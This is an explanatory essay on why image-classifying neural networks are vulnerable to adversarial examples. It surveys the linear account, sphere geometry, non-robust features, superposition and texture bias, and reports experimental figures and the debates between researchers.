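A deep network isn't a weighted sum, so the formula applies only if the network behaves almost linearly over the distance the attack covers. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by varying ε for a single digit and plotting all ten scores. The scores followed nearly straight line segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with Szegedy's picture of adversarial examples as rare points scattered among good ones. On the linear account, any large enough step in roughly the right direction will make the network misclassify the image.

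The account also predicts that scores will become extreme far from the training data. When the team fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, it gave some digit more than 50% confidence in 98.35% of cases, so its scores almost never indicated that no digit fit.

An RBF network gives high scores only to inputs near a stored pattern. When tested for comparison, it still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. However, it copes badly with ordinary variation, such as the same digit in a different position.

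Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a change in a direction that causes errors in one also causes errors in the others. When a maxout network and a single-layer classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The RBF network, which is much less linear, gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 54.3% of the time, still far more often than random guessing among the nine wrong digits would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the errors that networks share.

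The account has a more basic gap, because the attack's success also depends on the size and arrangement of the weights. The worked example assumed weights of 0.01. With weights a tenth as large, the shift would be 0.59, which usually wouldn't change a confident answer. Now suppose the weights stayed at 0.01 but followed a broad pattern of light and dark that varies a lot between photographs. If two photographs differed along that pattern by a quarter of the range at every pixel, their scores would differ by about 376, and a shift of 5.9 would be negligible. The attack succeeds because trained networks respond strongly to patterns that are very faint in ordinary pictures.

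The arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces such networks. One later explanation is that networks use non-robust features, which are faint patterns that do help predict the label. Another is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause in the geometry of the data. They invented a task without pictures, in which each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to say which sphere the point is on, and the correct rule is to measure its distance from the centre. Each sphere is a class by definition, so an altered point that stays on its sphere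 is certain to belong to the same class.

The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but a gradient search that stayed on the sphere found some. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was about 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. When the team repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

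Errors can be this rare and still this close because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever direction we choose as north. In 500 dimensions, the typical height of a point from the equator is about 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap around the north pole that contains 1% of the surface must therefore extend down to a height of about 0.10, which puts it near almost every other point. Any other set of errors covering 1% of the surface would be even closer to the average point.

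From this Gilmer and colleagues derived a limit that holds for any classifier on this task, whatever its design. If it is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. An accuracy of 99% gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to roughly one in 600,000. The networks they trained came close to the limit, including one with 29 million adjustable numbers. On this task, then, the only way to push the errors much further away is to make far fewer of them.

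A simpler network let the researchers see exactly what had gone wrong. Its decision amounts to computing

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answering "outer" if the total exceeds 1. The z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and the α's are numbers that the network learned. It is right everywhere only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 ended up in that range. With a million training points, 325 of them fell outside it (a figure caption in the paper gives 394), yet the network again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. The researchers put its error rate at around 10⁻²⁰.

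The network is so accurate because a random point's length is spread fairly evenly over the 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker can shift a point towards the coordinates whose coefficients are too large until the total passes 1. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that image networks may be accurate in a similar way, without anything like human understanding of the task.

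They also started the same network with all 500 coefficients in the right range and kept training it. The average loss went down, but coefficients drifted out of range, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Because ordinary training optimizes average performance, it can move a network away from a perfect solution.

### From spheres to photographs

Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit doesn't carry over directly to real data, even to data as simple as MNIST. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average straight-line distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, yet the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. So this geometry would allow a classifier to be wrong about as often with its errors five times as far away.

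The difference arises because a sphere is the same in all directions, whereas handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most. The researchers cut off another region along a direction in which digits barely vary. It contained only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the region was 0.084. So the distance to the errors depends on which directions a classifier relies on, and the linear account doesn't explain that either.

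Researchers have since proved several similar theorems for other idealised data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the sphere result a warning about geometry and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It adds that a robust classifier might exist that available training algorithms can't find.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the role of dimension more directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixel values but kept the content the same. Adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution increased, as both the linear account and the geometric theorems predict. Forcing the network to give a particular wrong label, as Szegedy had done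 with the ostriches, took only slightly more change than forcing it to give any wrong label.

But the study also undermines the theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Many of them assume that the pictures of each class are spread fairly smoothly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the space a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. When classes are that concentrated, those proofs no longer apply, and a robust classifier might exist. The researchers leave open whether the effect of dimension comes from the data or from how networks are built.

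Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the class more than 90% confidence. For a ResNet-50, these images varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while natural photographs of a class varied in about 20. If the "gibbon" region extends in nearly every direction, it will pass close to any panda photograph. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions did better under attack, as the hypothesis predicts.

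The comparison is partly circular, however. If a network is easy to attack, a small change can turn random noise into a "gibbon", so the samples will vary in almost as many dimensions as the noise they started from. The huge dimension may therefore be another measure of the vulnerability, and the correlation across networks doesn't show which causes which.

### A theorem about untrained networks

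In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove something close to the linear account for convolutional networks. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step flips the network's answer with probability at least 0.95, and the length of the step doesn't grow with the number of input values. In a larger picture, the same total change is spread over more pixels, so each pixel needs to change less.

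The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability: the network's output is at most some constant, the gradient at the input is at least some constant, and the gradient hardly changes over the distance of the step. The output therefore falls at a nearly steady rate along the step and crosses zero, where the answer switches.

The theorem has several conditions:

- the weights are random, as they are before training begins
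- there are only two classes
- the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and layers don't become much wider from one to the next
- the nonlinear function is smooth, which excludes the usual one that replaces negative values with zero (Daniely and Mehalel expect that a similar proof would cover it)

The random weights are the most serious restriction. An untrained network doesn't recognise anything, so flipping its answer doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and training may make a network either more or less sensitive. The constants in the proof are also very loose. For a picture the size of those in ImageNet, they seem to permit a change larger than the picture, so the theorem shows how the change needed to flip the answer scales with picture size, but not how small it is for a particular network.

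Still, the result suggests that a convolutional network can have this sensitivity before any training. But it can't explain transfer. Two networks with independently drawn random weights should have largely unrelated gradients, so a step that changes one network's classification would affect the other little more than random noise does. Szegedy's networks also started from different random weights, and some had no training digits in common, yet changes made for one caused errors in the others far more often than noise did. Their common weakness presumably comes from something they learned.

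## Learning from images with the wrong labels

Two experiments with wrong labels help show what separately trained networks learn in common. In one, researchers assigned labels at random, and the networks memorised them without learning anything that helped them label new photographs. In the other, each wrong label matched a change to the image that was too faint to see, and the networks learned to classify ordinary photographs fairly well.

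### Labels drawn at random

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) worked mostly with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "dog", "cat" and "truck". They replaced every training label with a random one, then trained several standard networks with the same settings they used for the real labels.

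A small version of Inception, a convolutional network related to GoogLeNet, got 100% of the random training labels right. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When trained with the real labels, the same network also reached 100% on its training photographs, but it scored 85.75% on new ones. On ImageNet, training fit 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

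The low scores on new photographs were inevitable, because random labels have no pattern to learn. But the networks fitted these labels surprisingly easily, with training taking at most a few times longer than with the correct labels. They even fitted random labels on images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than on photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than, say, two photographs of dogs do.

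Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n images with d values each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so such a network would need 103,072 weights. Their Inception network had about 1.65 million. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned any feature that dogs share. We also can't explain good results on new photographs by saying that the network was too small to memorise the training images.

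The usual precautions against memorising don't explain why networks do well on new photographs. Inception scored 85.75% on new photographs without random cropping or a penalty on large weights, and 89.05% with both. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that networks can fit their training data perfectly and also do well on new data.

Networks trained on random labels do learn something about pictures, however. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different pictures. It learned the new set faster than a network starting from scratch, even after the researchers scaled its weights back to their original size. This is partly because the filters in the first layer line up with the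 ways small patches of photographs vary most, whatever the labels are. With other settings, the earlier training slowed the network down. In both cases, its final accuracy on real labels was lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

### A dog under the label "cat"

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also trained networks on wrong labels, but they altered the pictures to go with them. The procedure runs as follows:

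1. Train an ordinary classifier on the real pictures and labels.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a target label for it, say "cat".
3. Follow the gradient to change the pixels, within a small budget, until the classifier labels the picture "cat".
4. Save the altered picture, which still looks like a dog, under the label "cat".
5. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the altered pictures alone.
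6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Each altered CIFAR-10 image could differ from the original by a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values in the image, that changes each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the labels mixed up.

For a random-target set, the researchers drew each picture's target label at random. For a fixed-target set, they gave every picture in a class the same target label, such as "cat" for dogs and "deer" for cats. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

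| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random-target set, pictures of dogs appear under every label, so a dog's visible shape is almost useless for predicting the label. The pictures labeled "cat" have little in common except that each contains a faint change that made the original classifier label it "cat".

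The fixed-target result is lower but more striking, because in that set the visible shape of a dog predicts the label "cat" perfectly. A person who studied these pictures would learn to call dogs cats. A network that relied on visible shapes would do the same, and would then get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so on many photographs the faint patterns must have outweighed the visible shapes.

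### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The test photographs are unaltered, so whatever the new network learned from the faint changes must also occur, in some form, in ordinary photographs of cats. If the changes had only exploited a quirk of the original classifier, the new network would have learned that quirk, which would not have helped it recognize cats in unaltered photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. In the simplest case there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

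E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

E stands for the average over all labelled images. A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Here "inf" means the lowest value that any allowed change can produce. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but doesn't satisfy the second even for γ = 0.

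Suppose one feature measures the shape of the ears and has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label, and an attacker can lower that agreement by at most 0.1. The agreement is still 0.7 in the worst case, so the feature is robust. Suppose another feature measures a faint pattern in the fur and has an agreement of 0.5, which the attacker can lower by as much as 2. Its worst-case agreement is −1.5, so it points to the wrong animal. The fur pattern still helps on ordinary photographs, so a classifier that uses both features will be more accurate there than one that uses only the ears, unless the two features carry the same information.

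This suggests that training makes networks respond so strongly to very faint patterns because using them lowers the loss. The arithmetic of the panda example did not explain why training has this effect.

It would also explain transfer, since the patterns are in the data and different networks can learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned more from the set were also misled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

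### A training set with the faint patterns removed

If the faint patterns cause the weakness, a network that never sees them should be harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't remove the patterns directly, so they used an adversarially trained classifier, which should ignore most of them.

For each training picture x, the researchers started from another picture chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until the two pictures produced similar numbers in the layer just before the adversarially trained classifier's final scores. They saved the result under x's label. Features that this classifier uses should now match the label, while any others left over from the starting picture should have no connection with it.

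A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures did well on normal test photographs and withstood a good share of attacks. Networks trained on a control set, made similarly but with an ordinary classifier, were accurate on normal photographs but had almost no resistance to attack. Both results held when the new network had a different design from the network used to make the pictures.

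The vulnerability therefore depends at least partly on what the training pictures contain, since the same training procedure produced a weak network from one set and a stronger one from another. It is unclear how much stronger. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked a network of the stronger kind with AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of attacks, while capping how much any pixel could change, and found limited robustness.

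### Did something else leak into the pictures?

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper, some with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the small changes might also slightly strengthen visible features. In the random-target set, a dog's shape is initially unrelated to the assigned label. But if the attack makes each picture very slightly more cat-shaped whenever the target is "cat", a network could learn from that faint but robust clue.

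To measure this, Goh trained a simple classifier on only ten features, all calculated to be robust. Trained on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so robust features may account for a fair part of the 63.3%. Trained on the fixed-target set, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing. The fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, and Goh thinks it plausible that they account for most of the accuracy from training on that set.

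In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) suspected that the original classifier was passing on what it had learned. He showed that a network can learn from a classifier's mistakes even on unaltered pictures. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those pictures with the wrong labels correctly classified 49.7% of ordinary test photographs.

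In a stranger version, Wallace had a classifier of handwritten digits label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be called an "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that this is the same effect. A half-trained classifier may call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green. A new network trained on this wrong label will learn to link green with frogs, which is useful on ordinary photographs.

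The two experiments differ, however, in how the classifier's knowledge enters the training data. In Wallace's, it enters through the labels, which came from the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues assigned labels by chance or by a fixed rule, so their classifier's knowledge could enter only through the changes to the pixels. Any information that leaked must therefore have been about which pixel patterns go with cats. Still, a network learned to read digits from pictures of dresses, which contain nothing a person would call part of an 8, so the word "feature" implies little in this debate.

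### Adversarial examples without useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that a new network can't learn from. The attack aims to change a picture so that one network gives the target label while ten other networks trained on the same task still give the correct label. This steers the attack away from patterns that the networks share. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment, moving every label one place along the list of classes and limiting the change to each pixel value to 8/255.

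| Kind of attack | Also misleads a freshly trained network | New network's accuracy on correct labels | New network's agreement with the moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Trained on Nakkiran's pictures, the new network learned to put dogs under the wrong label, as a person would. His attack still fooled its intended target 98.6% of the time. So a network also has weaknesses of its own that correspond to nothing useful in the data, and equally small changes to ordinary pictures can exploit them.

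Even with the ordinary attack, the network in this version followed the visible shapes more often than the faint patterns. When Nakkiran limited the straight-line distance instead, the network followed the faint patterns slightly more often, 33.2% to 27.3%. The relative influence of the two evidently depends on the attack.

He also built a case in which the data contain no fragile patterns. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by a large amount. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the training set, before it had memorised the wrong labels. But once it had memorised them, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture.

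Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that repairing a network's individual quirks therefore won't get rid of the problem. They also point out that the examples that failed to transfer were the ones that taught a new network nothing about ordinary photographs, as one would expect if shared features cause transfer. That seems right, and the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

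The formal definition is harder to defend. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for any robust feature one can write down a fragile function that gives the same values on every real picture. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition doesn't quite capture what they mean, but argue that their experiments rule out such artificial cases. If an attack had changed only the useless, fragile part of a feature, a network trained on the fixed-target set would have learned to link the useful part with the wrong label, and would have failed on ordinary photographs.

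### Useful for labelling, but for what else?

Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are of any use outside classification. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using the method described above for removing faint patterns, and trained networks on them in three ways that need no labels:

- recognising two altered copies of the same picture
- filling in hidden patches
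- removing noise that someone has added

They then fitted a single layer on top of each network to test how well its internal responses could be used to classify images, and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on the original pictures. They included ordinary training with labels as a fourth case. In the worst of the four, networks trained on the robust pictures kept 79% of the original accuracy and those trained on the non-robust pictures kept 31%. Adversarial examples made for networks trained one way also rarely worked on networks trained another way.

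The 2023 study concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that the features help to predict labels. A faint pattern may distinguish cats from dogs but be of little use to a network that has to fill in the missing half of a cat picture, because leaving the pattern out hardly changes the picture. The non-robust pictures were also made using a classifier, which presumably biased them towards patterns that classifiers use.

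However, this limits what we can claim in favor of the patterns. If the patterns a network uses to label an image "cat" are useful only for assigning labels, they are a poor basis for the other things we expect from someone who has the concept of a cat.

### Three features in two dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer's response to a picture is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature as a direction in this space. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the network can read each feature without interference from the others, but there are only as many such directions as dimensions.

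Superposition is the storing of more features than that, using arrows that aren't at right angles. It works tolerably well if most features are absent from most pictures. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the reading for feature j as

aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, vᵢ is its arrow, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures the overlap between two arrows. At right angles the overlap is zero. Anything the sum adds to aⱼ is interference.

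Suppose a network must store whiskers, wings and wheels in two dimensions. It can space three arrows of length 1 evenly around a circle:

- whiskers: (1, 0)
- wings: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wheels: (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between any two is −0.5. If a picture of a cat has whiskers at strength 1 and nothing else, the readings are 1 for whiskers and −0.5 for the other two. The network replaces negative values with zero, which makes all three readings correct. If a picture had whiskers and wheels both at full strength, the reading for each would be wrong, at only 0.5, but such pictures are rare.

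Now suppose the network detects whiskers only when the reading is above 0.8, and an attacker can change the strength of each feature by up to 0.15.

| Change to the picture | Whisker reading with three dimensions | Whisker reading with two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whiskers down by 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Whiskers down by 0.15, wings and wheels up by 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

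With three dimensions, the arrows can be at right angles, and the attack fails. With two, the slight traces of wings and wheels push the reading below 0.8, so the network fails to detect the whiskers. In a large network, an attacker can combine many more overlaps, much as the attack on the panda combined many small changes to pixels. This crowding also occurs in ordinary classifiers. ResNet-18, for example, computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from only 512 numbers.

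### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They could get a network to store more features by making the features rarer in the training data. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

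Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks approximate a layer's response as a combination of a few features, and they should be less accurate when the features are more crowded. The autoencoders were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for an ordinary one. In the last stage of the network, strong adversarial examples also activated about 351 of the autoencoder's features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures.

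Both findings fit the explanation, but the measure is indirect, and Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. So for real networks, they showed only that making a network more robust seems to reduce superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to testing the other direction. In their toy task, a network squeezes the input through a narrow layer, then picks the class with the most evidence. The researchers calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between arrows. Attacks found by gradient search scored 0.92 to 0.97 for similarity to it, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

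The toy task also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the features in the training data occurred independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the arrows representing those features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, every network was forced into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

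For photographs, the team put a narrow layer just before the final scores of a transformer and trained it on CIFAR-10. They measured how each attack affected the classes other than its starting point and target, and compared this with the effect predicted from the overlaps between arrows. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the narrow layer cut the network's accuracy on ordinary images to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and attacks still succeeded, but the correlation was only 0.16. Overlaps in the final layer therefore can't be the main reason for those attacks. Overlaps in earlier layers might be, but the main experiments didn't examine them.

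### Whether superposition replaces the feature account

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to create them, and that it complements the other explanations. In their view, a feature may be robust or fragile depending on its direction relative to the directions the network uses to make its decision.

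Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. He gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the faint features, so they had fewer to store and showed less superposition. The set-up made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the faint ones, and the largest change the attacker could make works out at several times the strength of a faint feature, so keeping the faint ones would have been almost pointless. The networks also only had to reproduce their input, not classify it.

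For now, superposition seems to add to the feature account rather than replace it. A new network can learn about ordinary cats from altered dogs only if something in the alterations also goes with ordinary cats, and interference alone doesn't provide that link. Gorton and Lewis's explanation of the experiment, which they didn't test, is that the alterations contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits", so it assumes useful features too. Superposition adds a reason why a change that makes a network label an image "cat" can look like noise, since the change may work by slightly disturbing many unrelated features.

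Superposition might also explain Nakkiran's examples, if each network has some overlaps that the others lack. Researchers could test this explanation on Stevinson's toy networks. If it is right, attacks that fool only one network should be very hard to find when correlated data force every network into the same arrangement.

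## A cat with elephant skin: texture, shape and background

Networks and people may disagree about patterns that anyone can see, as well as the faint patterns that attackers exploit and people can't see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by showing people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) pictures whose visible cues conflict. The best known has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a ResNet-50 gave it 63.9% for "Indian elephant", with no kind of cat among its top three labels. The same network gave the original photograph 71.1% for "tabby cat".

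### Making and scoring the hybrids

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as "cat", "bottle" and "airplane". They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no characteristic surface, so the "bottle" textures showed many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

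They combined the two kinds of picture by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new image until a network's responses to it meet two conditions. The responses that show which features appear where must match the network's responses to the object photograph. The statistics of which responses occur together, regardless of position, must match those for the texture picture. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and left the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category out of the main score.

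Ten people saw each image for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a flash of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. They grouped the networks' ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The result is usually given as a shape bias:

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

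The share of shape answers was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people, told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still often answered with the shape.

Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 such images and gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 200 answers that fit neither. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the score excludes answers that fit neither. A network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 920 that fit neither would also score 25%, although it rarely identifies either the shape or the texture. If a change in training cut the first network's texture answers from 600 to 100, its shape bias would rise to 67% even if it still gave only 200 shape answers.

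### A classifier that ignores where things are

Training on ImageNet may produce a preference for texture partly because classifying its images requires little else. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified a ResNet-50 so that it could only use small patches of an image. This network, BagNet, scores each patch separately for all 1,000 labels and averages the scores over the picture. An average doesn't depend on order, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a classifier, five loose wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

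BagNet's five best guesses included the right label 87.6% of the time when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it scored 80.5%, enough to match AlexNet.

The patches that counted most towards each label show which features BagNet relied on. It recognised book jackets mainly by their lettering, which led it to confuse them with printed T-shirts. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture also contained sliced cucumber, whose edges looked like an apple's.

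A classifier can therefore do well on ImageNet without using how the parts of an object fit together, so a good score there is no evidence that a network uses this information. This doesn't mean that ordinary networks work like BagNet, though VGG-16 seems to come fairly close. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserved their local statistics, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. Covering several distant parts of a photograph at once also changed VGG-16's output by roughly the sum of the changes from covering each part alone, as it must for BagNet. Deeper networks followed this pattern less closely.

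Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data to see whether networks would learn something else. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which leaves the large outlines but makes the surface useless as a clue. The table shows how often the right label was among the five best guesses when they trained and tested each network on the same kind of picture. (Their figures for BagNet on ordinary photographs are slightly lower than the original ones.)

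| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Repainting hurt the patch classifiers far more than the full network, which could combine information from across the picture. Training on the repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a version trained on both kinds of picture and then tuned on ordinary ones reached 76.7%. The network's design therefore doesn't prevent it from using shape, and Geirhos and colleagues attribute its usual reliance on texture to the ImageNet photographs.

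### The cow and the pasture

Suppose nearly every cow in a training set stands in a green pasture, and hardly any other animal does. A network that relies on the grass will do well on test photographs from the same source, but it will miss a cow on a beach and label an empty meadow as a cow. The grass is a shortcut, a cue that works on the test set but isn't part of what defines the object. Shortcut learning means learning to rely on such cues.

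The fingers holding a tench in photographs are a real example of a cue that isn't part of the object. A network that relies on them has learned what photographs of tench tend to contain without learning anything about the fish. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect this because the test photographs contain fingers too.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that texture is also a "shortcut", but elephant skin, unlike pasture, is part of the animal and moves with it. A network that relies on skin texture will fail on pencil drawings and toy elephants, and perhaps when rain or snow obscures the skin, but not merely because the elephant is in a new place. The team found that networks were much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes and line drawings. The team treated this result cautiously because networks generally do badly on pictures unlike those they were trained on, and made the hybrids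 partly to avoid this problem.

### Problems with the hybrid images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture cues in the hybrid images also carry colour and pieces of shape. For example, if a network answers "bottle" for an airplane covered in small bottles, it may have recognised the shape of a bottle, but the test records a texture answer.

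They also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, whereas the shape appears only once. A network that adds up evidence from the whole image will then favour the texture because there is more of it. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured this effect by erasing the texture from the background while leaving the shapes unchanged. Shape bias rose across their 86 models, and for ordinary networks it rose about as much as it would have from training on repainted pictures.

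People's answers are open to doubt as well. The icons they clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify the shapes and the textures in the hybrids separately. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If someone can't tell what a texture is, a shape answer is little evidence of which cue they prefer.

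Kim and colleagues add that the usual scoring counts only a short list of labels. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test records "cat". With the short list, convolutional networks gave the shape's label for 20% of the hybrids on average and the texture's label for 30%, a shape bias of 40%. With all labels allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%, a shape bias of 16%, and three-quarters of the answers matched neither cue.

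These are serious objections to the numbers, and I would not put much weight on the exact distance between 22% and 96%.

 

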